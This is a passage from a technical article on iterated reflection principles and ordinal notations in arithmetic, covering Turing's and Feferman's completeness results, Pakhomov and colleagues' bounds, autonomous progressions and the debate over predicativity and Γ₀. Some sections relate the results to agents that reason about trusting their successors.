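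Consider an infinite list of programs, each of which displays an answer and may revise it at any time. Let φ be the sentence "every program on the list eventually stops changing its answer". This sentence is Π3 because it has the form "for every program, there is a step such that, at every later step, the answer stays the same".

If φ is false, some program x never settles. This gives an endless sequence x, z₀, z₁, z₂, …, where each zₙ is a step after step n at which x changes its answer. A program can check any finite beginning of such a sequence, and these finite beginnings, called records here, are the positions of the ordering. If φ is true, no record can be extended forever. For example, if a program makes its last change at step 50, there is no possible value for z₅₀.

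If one record extends another, the longer record comes first in the ordering. Otherwise, the record with the smaller number at the first place where they differ comes first.

If some program x never settles, the ordering has an infinite descent, since the record (x, z₀) comes before (x), the record (x, z₀, z₁) comes before both, and so on. Conversely, suppose the ordering has an infinite descent. The first entries of its records never increase, so they eventually stay the same. From then on the second entries never increase, so they eventually stay the same too, and likewise for every later entry. These final values form an endless sequence recording a program that never settles. The ordering is therefore well-founded exactly when φ is true.

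A similar ordering exists for every arithmetical sentence. More complicated sentences need more elaborate records, but an endless record still amounts to a complete refutation of the sentence. PA can prove that the records form a linear ordering even if it can neither prove nor refute the sentence.

### From the ordering to the sentence

PA cannot directly express that an ordering is well-founded, because that is a claim about all possible infinite descents and PA's language refers only to numbers. The second step therefore uses transfinite induction, which has one axiom for each arithmetical property. Each axiom is the statement that if each position has the property whenever all earlier positions have it, then every position has it.

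PA with transfinite induction along the ordering of records proves φ. Suppose some program x never settles. For each step y, let z_y be the first step after y at which x changes its answer. The records (x), (x, z₀), (x, z₀, z₁) and so on then form a trail that an arithmetical formula can define. For every record on the trail, another record on the trail comes earlier in the ordering. So if no record before p is on the trail, p isn't either. By transfinite induction, no record is on the trail, but (x) is. This contradiction shows that every program settles.

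For the general case, Pakhomov and colleagues use ACA₀, a theory about sets of numbers as well as numbers. ACA₀ proves that the sentence is true exactly when its ordering is well-founded. Adding the axiom that the ordering is well-founded to ACA₀ yields the same arithmetical theorems as adding transfinite induction along the ordering to PA, because any structure that satisfies the enlarged PA also satisfies the enlarged ACA₀ if we take its sets to be those that arithmetical formulas define. If the sentence is true, so are the added axioms, and PA with transfinite induction proves the sentence.

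### Obtaining the induction from reflection

The third step shows that the progression along the ordering proves the induction it needs. Let θ be the statement that, for every suitable ordering and every position a in it, the theory at a proves transfinite induction up to each position b below a. Proving θ by working upwards through the ordering would require transfinite induction, which PA may be unable to justify.

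Löb's theorem avoids the circle. If PA proves "if PA proves θ, then θ", then PA proves θ. So one can work in PA, assume that PA proves θ, and try to derive θ:

1. Take a position b below a. Since PA proves θ, it also proves that, for every position c below b, the theory at b proves induction up to c.
2. The theory at a contains PA and uniform reflection for the theory at b. It therefore proves that induction up to c holds for every c below b.
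3. Now take a property that a position has whenever all earlier positions have it. For any c below b, induction up to c shows that every position before c has the property, so c has it too. Every position below b therefore has the property, which is what induction up to b requires.

This establishes θ. The second step depends on uniform reflection because there may be infinitely many positions c below b, and the theory at a must prove one statement that covers all of them. Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting an equal, makes this proof possible.

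To get induction along the whole ordering, one adds a position at the top. The theory at that position proves induction up to every position of the original ordering, and uniform reflection for that theory combines these results into one. If the original ordering's length is the ordinal α, the progression therefore proves the sentence at α+1.

Pakhomov and colleagues argue that Feferman could have found a proof like this, because both Löb's theorem and Schütte's result were available by 1956. Schütte gave a method for searching for a proof of any sentence with the ω-rule. If the sentence is true, the search produces a tree that is a proof, and if it is false, the tree has an infinite branch. The points of this tree can also serve as positions in a progression. Each point has a list of formulas, and the theory just above that point proves that at least one of them is true. The list at the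 root contains only the original sentence, so the theory just above the root proves that sentence. For a sentence built up in k steps, the ordering of the points is shorter than ω^(ω·(k+1)), which is well below Feferman's bound.

### How many levels are needed

The orderings can be much shorter. In 1990, Chris Ash and Julia Knight published a method that turns any Π(2n+1) sentence into a computable ordering. The ordering has length ω^n if the sentence is true, and otherwise contains a copy of the fractions, so it has infinite descents. Adding a top position, as before, shows that length ω^n + 1 is enough for every true Π(2n+1) sentence. So the length depends on how many times "every" and "some" alternate in the sentence, not on how hard mathematicians find it to prove.

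For n = 0 the sentence is Π1. The ordering starts with one position, and a program checks 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a number fails the check, the program adds a copy of the fractions after that position. If the sentence is true, no number fails, so the ordering keeps its single position. The added top position brings the total to two, so level 2 proves the sentence.

Pakhomov and colleagues remark that one level is enough. A similar trick from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. It uses a program that lists the usual axioms of PA, but also lists 0 = 1 if it ever finds a number that fails the check. If the sentence is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. PA can also prove that if the theory this program describes is consistent, then no number fails. Adding one consistency statement to PA, written using this description of PA, is therefore enough to prove the sentence.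 Kleene's notations don't allow this choice of description at the finite levels. Turing had to go to ω+1 because ω is the first ordinal whose notation contains a program.

For n = 1 the bound is ω+1, which covers both Π2 and Π3 sentences. A simple ordering shows how this works for the Π2 sentence "π contains infinitely many nines". A program reads the digits of π in order and adds one position for each, grouping the positions into blocks:

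- A nine starts a new block above everything added so far.
- Any other digit goes at the bottom of the current block.

If π contains infinitely many nines, the ordering consists of one finite block after another, so its length is ω. If π contains only finitely many, the last block keeps growing downwards, which creates an infinite descent. Adding a top position in the first case gives length ω+1, so if π does contain infinitely many nines, the theory at ω+1 along this ordering proves it.

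Length ω is not enough to prove every true Π2 sentence. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so in an ordering of length ω it uses reflection only up to some position with a finite number k of positions below it. It is then a true Σ2 sentence that some list of k positions contains all the earlier ones. With this sentence as an extra axiom, an ordinary finite level of the progression proves everything provable along the unusual ordering up to that position. So every sentence provable along any ordering of length ω follows from the ordinary finite levels together with the true Σ2 sentences. As with T*, provability from these axioms is Σ2, so some true Π2 sentence is not provable from them.

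The same reasoning applies higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. For each n from 1 onwards, Pakhomov and colleagues prove that some true Π(2n) sentence is not provable along any suitable ordering of length ω^n or less. Since every Π(2n) sentence is also a Π(2n+1) sentence, ω^n + 1 is exactly the length required for both classes.

Kleene's O needs longer orderings because a program can tell from a notation in O whether it is a limit or a successor. In the ordering for the nines of π, the added top position is a limit if the nines never stop, and comes directly after the highest position of the last block if they do. A program would therefore have to settle whether the nines stop before it could build a notation with the same structure. Replacing each position with an endless row of positions avoids this, because the top is then a limit in either case. This makes the ordering longer by one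 power of ω, and the bound for true Π(2n+1) sentences becomes ω^(n+1) + 1.

| True sentences | Level needed with any suitable computable ordering | Level that is enough in Kleene's O |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | 1 | ω+1 |
| Π2 and Π3 | ω+1 | ω²+1 |
| Π4 and Π5 | ω²+1 | ω³+1 |

Every arithmetical sentence belongs to some class of this kind, so in either system every true sentence is provable below ω^ω, which is far lower than Feferman's original bound. Jens Erik Fenstad published a similar result in 1968, but a reviewer found a mistake in the proof. Pakhomov and colleagues also show that no smaller ordinal works as an overall bound for Kleene's O, but they only suspect that the bound for each class is the best possible.

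Feferman also proved that there are paths through Kleene's O whose theories together prove every true arithmetical sentence. A path is a sequence of notations in which each lies below the next, so different truths don't need unrelated notations. Walsh notes, however, that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

### Reflection without excluded middle

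These results assume classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. Intuitionistic logic drops this assumption and requires a proof of "A or B" to establish one of the two. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic. Frittaion shows that, over Heyting arithmetic, iterated consistency and local reflection still prove exactly what follows from the base theory and the true Π1 sentences.

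Iterated uniform reflection proves less over Heyting arithmetic than over PA. It proves exactly the sentences that the recursive ω-rule proves. Albert Dragalin announced this result in 1969, and Frittaion gives a new proof. In PA the rule proves every true sentence, but in intuitionistic logic it proves only sentences for which a program can find the number said to exist or choose the correct alternative. "Every program either halts or runs forever" is true in classical logic, but no amount of iterated uniform reflection over Heyting arithmetic proves it, because a program that chose the correct alternative in each case would solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

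The classical theorem still holds for sentences written without "or" and "some". Uniform reflection over Heyting arithmetic proves every true sentence of this kind, and every arithmetical sentence has a classically equivalent version in this form. Other sentences can be true and backed up by a program but still not be provable. Frittaion's example is Markov's principle, which says that if a search cannot fail forever, it eventually succeeds. A program can back this up by running the search, but Frittaion states that uniform reflection never proves the principle in its general form.

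## Why the choice of notation decides what is proved

Suppose an agent wants to know whether every number has some property P that a program can check. Turing's construction gives it a number u whose theory proves that every number has P, whether or not this is true. Before relying on the proof, the agent has to know that u is a correct notation for ω+1, and u is correct only if every number has P.

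Michael Rathjen and Wilfried Sieg object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that anyone who recognises that u is correct must already know that the claim is true, so they gain nothing from the proof. Feferman's theorem has the same circularity, because recognising a correct notation whose theory proves a sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

The shorter proof by Pakhomov and colleagues also applies to every arithmetical sentence φ, whether or not φ is true. It gives one ordering for φ and another for "not φ", and PA proves that both are linear. Iterated reflection along the first ordering proves φ, and along the second it proves "not φ". Exactly one ordering is well-founded, so an agent that decides which to follow is also deciding whether to believe φ.

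Turing recognised the problem, and Walsh quotes his remark that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", since anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming Fermat's theorem when they accepted the notation. According to Walsh, Feferman also emphasised that his results have limited significance for what anyone can come to know. The theorems rule out one objection to iterated reflection, that some arithmetical truths lie beyond it however one continues, but they don't help an agent find out which sentences are true.

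### One odd description of the axioms is enough

Turing's proof goes up to level ω+1, but Franzén (2003) points out in *Progressions of theories*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that it never uses the infinitely many consistency statements added along the way. It needs only an odd description of a theory's axioms. Franzén considers the construction no more informative than a "collapsed" version that adds a single consistency statement to the starting theory.

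The collapsed version uses the previous section's program, which lists the axioms of PA but adds 0 = 1 if it finds a number without P. Let C be the sentence "the axioms this program lists are consistent".

Suppose first that every number has P. Then C is true, and PA + C proves the claim, because PA proves that C would be false if any number lacked P.

Now suppose that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have P but 5 does not. The program adds 0 = 1 when it reaches 5, so C is false. The reasoning inside PA is unchanged, so PA + C still proves that every number has P. But PA also proves by direct calculation that 5 lacks P, so PA + C is inconsistent.

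PA proves that "the program lists exactly the axioms of PA" is equivalent to "every number has P". Knowing that the description is correct therefore amounts to knowing that every number has P. It also follows that PA + C has the same theorems as PA with two extra axioms, the ordinary sentence Con(PA), which comes from the reflection step, and "every number has P", which comes from the description.

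For example, let P be the property of not coding a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA, yet PA + C proves that ZFC is consistent. With the usual description of the same axioms, adding one consistency statement to PA gives a theory far too weak to prove this.

As Franzén notes, Gödel's theorem still applies to the odd description because a program produces the list. PA therefore can't prove C. Feferman had earlier found descriptions of PA's axioms for which PA proves the corresponding consistency statement, but no program follows those descriptions.

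The difference between descriptions also affects agents that have no interest in whether every number has P. Suppose a parent's theory contains uniform reflection for PA, stated with the usual description, and the parent considers a successor that uses the odd program to recognise axioms. If every number has P, the successor reasons from exactly the axioms that the parent trusts. But to apply its own reflection axioms to the successor, the parent must connect the two descriptions. The obvious way is to prove that the odd program never adds 0 = 1, which is the claim that every number has P. A parent that can't prove this can't approve the successor by that route. An ordinary change to the axiom checker, such as making it faster, should cause no trouble as long as the parent can prove that the new version accepts nothing the old one rejects.

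### Different theories at the same ordinal

"The theory at ω+1" is ambiguous, because the consistency statement added at that level depends on the program in the notation for ω. The usual program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

For example, "the usual theory at ω+1 is consistent" is a true Π1 sentence, so Turing's construction gives another notation for ω+1 whose theory proves it. The usual theory does not prove it, by Gödel's second theorem.

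A different way of assigning theories to notations would not remove this dependence, as long as the theories keep getting stronger. Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, an encyclopedia article, attributes this result to Turing. One can prove it by supposing that the theorems depend only on the ordinal:

1. Since the theories keep getting stronger, some sentence B is provable at ω²+1 but not at ω².
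2. For any claim "every number has P", write a program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on. While the numbers pass, it outputs notations for 0, ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. After a failure, it goes up by only one level at a time.
3. If every number passes, the limit of the outputs is ω². If 5 is the first to fail, the outputs are 0, ω, ω·2, ω·3, ω·4, ω·4+1, ω·4+2 and so on, and their limit is ω·5. The notation for the limit is correct in both cases.
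4. One level above the limit is ω²+1 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, it is a level below ω², such as ω·5+1. So B is provable there exactly when every number has P.
5. A program that searched for proofs of B would therefore confirm every true claim of this form and no false one. Applied to claims such as "this program never halts", it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

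Feferman concludes that the choice of notation is crucial, and doubts that progressions can serve their purpose without a clear reason for choosing one notation over another. For a chain of agents, the ordinal still determines how many approvals are possible, because that depends only on how the levels descend. But it doesn't determine what the agents can prove, so designers who specify only that the first agent starts at ω² have not fully specified its theory.

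### Adopting a theory on a guess

All the notations in the last argument were correct, but in Turing's own construction a false claim gives an incorrect notation. If P first fails at 5, the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then outputs u forever. This places u, the successor of the supposed limit, beneath that limit, so the theory at u is inconsistent, as in the earlier example of a faulty notation.

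These results are not about agents, but they apply to an agent that acts on proofs. Suppose the agent can't settle whether every number has P, guesses that u is correct, and adopts the theory at u. If the guess is wrong, its new theory proves every sentence, including "this action serves the goal" for every action. The agent is then in the same position as one that has adopted its own reflection principle.

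The agent might notice a failure at 5 almost immediately. If the first failure is at a number with a trillion digits, the agent could rely on a false claim for a very long time without meeting a contradiction.

With more complex sentences, the theory could be false but consistent, and the agent would have no internal sign of the mistake. An example is the ordering from the previous section for "π contains infinitely many nines". Even if the nines stop, the progression along that ordering proves that they continue. No finite check can refute this, because another nine could still appear after any amount of searching.

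An agent that adds "every number has P" as an axiom takes a similar risk, but anyone reading its axioms can see the assumption. A theory described as PA with consistency added up to level ω+1 looks like something anyone who accepts PA should accept. A reviewer would have to examine the program inside the notation to discover that the theory depends on an open question.

The danger is much smaller for agents that only move down to lower notations. In Kleene's system, every notation below a correct one is also correct, and its theory is part of the higher notation's theory. If the designers choose a correct notation for the first agent, no successor can arrive at an incorrect one. An agent that moves up needs a new judgement, which can be wrong, that its notation is correct each time it goes beyond the levels already known to be correct.

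### How hard it is to recognise a notation

Choosing a notation involves guesswork because no program can reliably test whether a notation is correct. No program can even list all the correct ones, and testing them is much harder than that fact alone suggests, because the set of correct notations, Kleene's O, is Π¹₁-complete. A Π¹₁ statement begins with "for every infinite sequence of numbers" or "for every set of numbers", followed by an arithmetical condition. "This ordering has no infinite descent" is an example, because it means that every infinite sequence of positions fails to descend at some step. "Complete" means that a program can turn any Π¹₁ question into a question about whether a particular number belongs to O.

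Every arithmetical sentence counts as Π¹₁, since putting "for every set" in front of it doesn't change its meaning. A device that could decide membership in O could therefore decide every arithmetical sentence without proving anything in a progression.

Franzén uses this point against the philosopher Stewart Shapiro. Shapiro had written that, by Feferman's theorem, anyone who could decide membership in O could find the truth value of every arithmetical sentence by generating the theorems of the theories at all the correct notations. Franzén replies that the conclusion doesn't need Feferman's theorem, because logicians already knew that O was Π¹₁-complete. *Truth and Turing* likewise calls the apparent insight from Turing's theorem illusory and traces it to the complexity of O.

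In a sense Turing confined the non-mechanical steps to one kind of judgement, but that judgement is generally harder than the arithmetical questions it was meant to help answer.

Some notations are still easy to recognise as correct. For example, a loop that prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on clearly gives a notation for ω. Franzén allows for this when he says that a theory in the progression expresses part of our implicit mathematical knowledge if we know that its notation is correct. The objection applies to notations whose correctness is as uncertain as the sentence they are used to prove.

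### Fixing one path for every question

An agent might avoid choosing a new notation for each sentence by following a single path through Kleene's O that contains a notation for every computable ordinal. The theories along some of these paths together prove every arithmetical truth, but Walsh reports that none of those paths has even a Σ¹₁ definition. Such a definition begins with "there is a set of numbers such that" and continues with an arithmetical condition.

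Unlike any of the complete paths, the set of true sentences of arithmetic has a definition of this form. A sentence is true exactly when it belongs to some set of sentences that obeys the usual rules for truth, such as containing "A and B" exactly when it contains both A and B.

Other paths are easier to define, but progressions along them prove much less. In *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962), Feferman and Clifford Spector found that a progression along any path with a Π¹₁ definition fails to prove some true Π1 sentence. Franzén observes in *Consistency of formal systems* (2003) that one can therefore iterate uniform reflection through all the computable ordinals and still not prove every true Π1 sentence.

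Kreisel (1972) strengthened the result in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π¹₁-paths*. Some questions have one case for each number, such as whether program n runs forever. If the progression along a Π¹₁ path settles every case of such a question, an ordinary program could already have answered them all.

A theorem of Spector's about O implies that if every case has an answer somewhere on a Π¹₁ path, then some single level of the path answers them all. A program can list the axioms of the theory at that level, so it could solve the whole problem by listing the theory's theorems and waiting for the answer to each case.

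No program can decide which programs run forever, so for some program the progression proves neither that it halts nor that it runs forever. That program must run forever, because if it halted, PA could prove so by following the computation to its end. The progression therefore fails to prove a true Π1 sentence of the form "program n runs forever".

Franzén points out that incompleteness along Π¹₁ paths doesn't depend on the details of how one defines the theories, whereas the completeness theorems depend essentially on odd descriptions of axioms. The incompleteness result is therefore more informative for an agent. An agent that fixes a Π¹₁ path before it looks at the questions won't solve a problem like the halting problem, even if it iterates reflection through every computable ordinal.

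### Well-behaved notations

One could reply that no sensible designer would use a notation built from an unsolved problem. Franzén contrasts Turing and Feferman's approach, which starts with the notations and then selects a path, with Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev's, which starts with a single well-behaved ordering and defines the progression along it. Designers who choose the ordering before they know which questions will come up can't build the answers into it.

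Turing had hoped to classify theorems by "depth", according to how large an ordinal their proofs require. His completeness theorem showed that this fails for Π1 sentences if the notation can be chosen freely, because every true one is then provable by level ω+1. Pakhomov and colleagues describe Feferman's upper bound as a negative result for the same reason. But they add that with natural notations, the number of reflection steps needed to reach a theory does indicate its strength.

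Walsh describes Beklemishev's measure of this kind, which starts from a theory much weaker than PA and adds consistency statements along a standard ordering. A theory's score is the number of levels of this progression that it contains. PA scores ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA + Con(PA) scores ε₀·2. In the standard cases, these scores agree with those from other methods. For example, Gerhard Gentzen had already proved the consistency of PA by induction up to ε₀. Beklemishev's measure is informative only for theories whose Π1 theorems closely match some level of the progression. The theories that mathematicians use seem to have this property, but not every theory does.

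Using a fixed computable ordering means giving up completeness, because all the theories along it combine into one theory, to which Gödel's theorem applies.

Nobody has found a general way to say which orderings are well-behaved, though one would still be useful. Even an ordering of a small ordinal can be badly behaved. Kreisel showed that for any reasonable consistent theory T, induction along a suitably strange version of ω proves that T is consistent. A program builds this ordering by checking each number in turn to see whether it codes a proof of a contradiction in T. It places each new number above all the earlier ones until it finds such a proof, and from then on it places each new number below all the earlier ones. If T is consistent, the result is the usual order of the numbers. If T is inconsistent, the numbers eventually descend forever. Induction along the ordering rules out this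 descent, so it proves that T is consistent.

A notation can make far less provable than the size of its ordinal suggests, as well as far more. Walsh reports Beklemishev's result that for any reasonable theory and any computable ordinal, however large, the ordinal has some strange notation along which induction is too weak to prove the theory consistent.

Raatikainen (2006), in *Feferman's natural well-ordering problem*, traces the question of what makes an ordering natural to the second problem in Feferman's essay *Three conceptual problems that bug me*. Tait (2006), in a post also titled *Feferman's natural well-ordering problem*, says that suitable restrictions are obvious for PA and for a well-studied range of stronger theories. These restrictions require the theory to prove that certain definitions of functions work. Defining a natural system of notations in general and in advance remains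 unsolved. Walsh sees no convincing evidence that a precise definition is possible.

Beklemishev has proposed building notations for PA from reflection principles themselves. Each notation is a stack of consistency statements, some ordinary and some stronger, and the notations are ordered by their strength over a weak theory. If reflection principles are the canonical way to specify PA, then the notations come from the theory itself rather than from a logician's choice. Walsh finds the idea promising, but thinks the existing results are too coarse to single out this system over others that yield incorrect measures of the strength of theories.

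The missing definition of a natural notation is a minor problem for a designer who wants to start an agent at ω² or ε₀, because the usual notations for these ordinals are explicit and people can examine them. It is more serious for an agent that has to extend its own system of notations, since the designers can't give it a general test for naturalness. Feferman describes a restriction that logicians adopted when they returned to the subject in the late 1950s, under which a progression may use a notation only after an earlier stage has proved it correct.

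## Climbing only along orderings already proved well-founded

Logicians call a progression autonomous if it climbs only along orderings already proved well-founded. Proving a notation correct here means proving that its ordering is well-founded. Strahm (2016), in *Unfolding schematic systems*, traces the rule to Kreisel and Feferman. He begins with Gödel's remark that thinking about any formal account of proof yields new axioms "exactly as evident and justified" as the original ones. An agent that follows the rule must justify its notations to the same standard.

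Requiring the agent to prove an ordering well-founded before climbing along it makes Turing's construction harmless, because the agent must settle the question encoded in the notation before using it. The requirement also rules out bad guesses about well-foundedness if the agent's present theory is sound, since every ordering that theory proves well-founded is then well-founded. The next theory is therefore also sound.

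### Transfinite induction and Gentzen's bound

As before, transfinite induction stands in for well-foundedness. Let X be a property about which the theory assumes only that a position has X whenever all earlier positions have it. Induction up to α then shows that every position below α has X.

Induction along ω is ordinary induction. Induction along ω², the infinite book, uses ordinary induction along the lines of each page and again along the pages. Gentzen's method goes much further, turning induction up to α into induction up to ω^α. An exponent a is safe if, for every b, whenever all positions below b have property X, all positions below b + ω^a have it too.

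1. The exponent 0 is safe. Since ω^0 = 1, the only new position is b itself, and all earlier positions have X.
2. If a is safe, so is a+1. A stretch of length ω^(a+1) is an endless row of stretches of length ω^a, and ordinary induction covers the row.
3. If every exponent below a limit a is safe, so is a, because each position below b + ω^a already lies below b + ω^c for some c less than a.

Safety therefore spreads upwards just as X does. Induction up to α, applied to safety instead of X, shows that every exponent below α is safe, and one more step shows that α is too. The case b = 0 then shows that every position below ω^α has X.

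PA can extend its proof of well-foundedness from ω to ω^ω in this way, then to ω^(ω^ω), and so on. But each extension needs induction for a more complicated property than the one before. Because a proof has finite length, it can include any fixed number of these extensions but never all of them. The first ordinal above all the ordinals reached this way is ε₀, which Freund (2018) describes as the smallest α with ω^α = α. This equation is also why Gentzen's method gives nothing new when applied at ε₀.

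PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself, because Gentzen proved Con(PA) from induction up to ε₀. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal, so one contradiction would start an infinite descent. According to Walsh, almost everyone accepts the rest of Gentzen's argument as finitary, so the well-foundedness of ε₀ is the only assumption in dispute.

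### What a round of reflection adds

PA can verify that Gentzen's method works at every storey, so it proves "for every n, PA proves induction up to the nth storey". Uniform reflection for PA, RFN(PA), turns this into "for every n, induction holds up to the nth storey". Every position below ε₀ lies below some storey, so induction up to ε₀ follows. Kreisel and Azriel Lévy also proved the converse, so adding RFN(PA) to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀, as *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) recounts.

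An agent deciding whether to accept RFN(PA) is thus deciding whether finite expressions such as ω^(ω²+1) + ω³ + 5 can form an endless descending sequence. Freund states a narrower version of the equivalence, in which PA's Π2 theorems are all true exactly when no primitive recursive program (one whose loops all have limits fixed in advance) lists such a sequence.

Once the agent has induction up to ε₀, it can apply Gentzen's method again, starting from ε₀+1. The tower ω^(ε₀+1), ω^(ω^(ε₀+1)) and so on approaches ε₁, the next ordinal β that satisfies ω^β = β. A second round of reflection yields induction up to ε₁, and therefore up to every ordinal below ε₂. In general, the theory at level α proves induction up to each ordinal below ε_α.

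An exact theorem of this form holds for a closely related progression. That progression starts from ACA₀, which has the same arithmetical theorems as PA, and each round adds reflection for Π¹₁ statements. After α rounds, the provable well-orderings are exactly those shorter than ε_α. Pakhomov and Walsh restate this result in *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) from their earlier *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018).

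### Where the climb stops

Suppose an agent starts with PA and follows the rule. It proves induction up to ω and moves to level ω. There it can prove induction up to ε₅, because ε₅ is below ε_ω, so it may move to level ε₅. From there it can reach any level below ε_(ε₅). An agent that goes as far as possible each time has these choices:

| Move | Levels open to the agent | Induction it can prove afterwards |
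|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, which is PA | up to any ordinal below ε₀ |
| First | any below ε₀ | up to any ordinal below ε_(ε₀) |
| Second | any below ε_(ε₀) | up to any ordinal below ε_(ε_(ε₀)) |

The bounds approach the smallest α with ε_α = α, written φ₂(0). No sequence of moves reaches it, since ε_α is below φ₂(0) whenever α is. Strahm gives the same ordinal for a related system, in which each use of a substitution rule takes the reasoner from α to ε_α.

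The agent can keep climbing forever without reaching φ₂(0). Let U be the theory that combines all the levels below φ₂(0). U proves that, for every n, U proves induction up to the nth bound, but it cannot conclude that induction holds up to every bound. RFN(U) would allow that inference and give induction up to φ₂(0), but no theory in the climb contains RFN(U). The same problem arises for PA at ε₀, where the agent could add a round of reflection because the rule permitted level 1, but at φ₂(0) the rule permits no further rounds.

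The rule still permits some odd notations, but they do no damage. In *Re: Progressions of theories*, a follow-up to his mailing-list post, Franzén (2003) observes that for any α below ε₀, a modified version of Turing's trick gives a permitted notation for ω+1 whose theory proves that the usual theory at α is consistent. For an infinite α, the notation can be built with a program that outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on while it searches for a contradiction in the theory at α. If it finds one, it switches to the usual notations for α, α+1, α+2 and so on. PA can prove that the result is well-founded in either case, so the agent may use it. If the theory at α were inconsistent, the theory at the program's limit would contain it and be inconsistent too. The consistency statement at the next level therefore implies that the theory at α is consistent.

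The agent gains nothing here that it couldn't have gained under the rule, because the usual theory at α+1 proves the same consistency statement. Strange notations don't raise the ceiling in the progression over ACA₀ either, because α rounds give ε_α for every notation of α. But Franzén's example means that "provable at level ω+1" is a poor measure of difficulty even when the agent must justify every notation it uses.

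### Predicative analysis and Γ₀

The best-known autonomous progressions come from predicativism, a view that Poincaré, Russell and Weyl each advocated at some point. A predicativist may define a set by referring to the natural numbers and to sets already built, but not to the totality of all sets. Sets are therefore built in stages, which raises the question of how many stages a predicativist can justify.

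Kreisel proposed that a well-ordering of stages becomes available only when someone has defined it and recognised it as a well-ordering at an earlier stage. *Poincaré-Weyl's predicativity: going beyond Γ0* explains that without the recognition requirement, the stages run through every computable ordinal. Feferman and Schütte independently discovered in the early 1960s that the requirement stops them at the much smaller ordinal Γ₀.

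Γ₀ is defined using a sequence of functions named after Oswald Veblen. The first, φ₀, takes β to ω^β. Each later function lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged, so φ₁(β) is ε_β. Γ₀ is the smallest α with φ_α(0) = α.

A move in the predicative climb goes from α to φ_α(0), which is usually far beyond ε_α. These moves are longer because reflection on statements about sets can supply new sets. When a theory proves, for each n, that a set-building step can be repeated n times, uniform reflection gives one statement covering every n. From that statement the agent can build a set that combines all the repetitions, then use the set to prove induction along longer orderings. Starting from 1, the moves lead to ε₀, then to φ_ε₀(0), and so on towards Γ₀.

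Later systems whose axioms don't mention ordinals have the same limit, Γ₀. In Feferman's "unfolding" programme, one starts with a system of arithmetic and asks which operations, predicates and principles anyone who accepts it ought to accept. Strahm reports that the full unfolding of ordinary arithmetic has the same strength as predicative analysis below Γ₀. This agreement makes it unlikely that the limit is an artifact of one formalism.

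### Weaver's challenge

Weaver argues in *Predicativity beyond Γ0* that all of these systems are wrong about predicativism, while conceding that their agreement looks like good evidence. The moves start from γ₀ = 1 and reach the ordinals γ₁, γ₂ and so on. The argument that takes a predicativist from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same for every n. Someone who understands it and accepts ordinary induction should conclude that every γₙ is well-founded, and the well-foundedness of Γ₀ follows immediately.

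The formal dispute is whether to state the principle as a rule or as an axiom. The rule lets anyone who has proved that a is a correct notation use the theorems of the theory at a. The axiom states that for every a, if a is a correct notation, then the theorems of the theory at a hold. The rule is enough to prove each ordinal below Γ₀ well-founded, but not Γ₀ itself, which can be proved well-founded with the axiom. Weaver asks why a predicativist who accepts every use of the rule would reject the axiom.

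Kreisel offered three answers over the years, and Weaver replies to each:

- The axiom involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each use of the rule involves the concept just as much.
- The later proofs use sets that do not yet exist at the earlier stages, so nobody can survey all the proofs at once. Weaver, who finds this passage hard to interpret, replies that the same reasoning would stop a predicativist from reaching even stage ω, since that requires seeing that stage n exists for every n without building the stages one by one.
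- The right to use the theory at a comes from the details of the formal proof that a is well-founded. Weaver regards this as a hope for an argument, since Kreisel admitted that nobody had yet formulated which details were needed.

Feferman replied that the objection concerns progressions along ordinals and does not apply to his later systems. Weaver finds a different impredicative assumption in each of those systems.

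Two results about theories of sets support Weaver's point about induction. ATR₀ is equivalent, over a weak base theory, to the principle that if α is well-founded, so is φ_α(0). Its ordinal is still Γ₀, because ATR₀ has induction only for sets, which does not cover the statement "γₙ is well-founded". ATR adds induction for every statement in the language, and Pakhomov and Walsh calculate its ordinal as Γ_ε₀. So once a reasoner accepts the general step, ordinary induction is enough to pass Γ₀.

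Weaver also argues that the rule assumes too much. A proof that a is well-founded gives induction for sets, but the argument that the theory at a is sound needs induction for the property "the theory at b is sound". A predicativist has no reason to think that this property defines a set. In *Predicative well-ordering* (2018), he describes this as a gap between induction up to α and recursion up to α, which builds a sequence of sets of length α. He thinks nobody will find a predicative argument that gets from induction to recursion.

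Extending induction from sets to all properties adds considerable strength, and how much again depends on whether it is added as a rule or an axiom. The rule, known as the bar rule, gives a system with ordinal φ₂(0) when added to arithmetical set theory, according to Strahm. The axiom scheme, added to ACA₀, gives the theory of Bar Induction, whose ordinal is the Bachmann-Howard ordinal, far above Γ₀.

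Weaver's account of predicativism goes beyond Γ₀ to at least the small Veblen ordinal. *Poincaré-Weyl's predicativity* also argues for going further. In *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022), Weaver climbs past Γ₀ with truth predicates instead of reflection, and calls the received analysis "utter nonsense". In 2016, Strahm still held to the received view, describing Γ₀ as the limiting number of predicativity. In *Predicativity*, Feferman allows that the word covers several ideas, which may lead to different logical analyses.

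Weaver seems to have the better argument about what a person is committed to, because Kreisel's answers would also undermine the steps that Kreisel accepts. But Feferman and Schütte's calculations are not in doubt. For an artificial agent, the choice between rule and axiom is a design decision. A program can adopt the theory indexed by an ordering whenever it proves that the ordering is well-founded, even though its own theory does not prove that doing so is always safe. Such a program stops at the limit Feferman and Schütte calculated, even if a thoughtful predicativist would go further.

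### Reflection as a measure of strength

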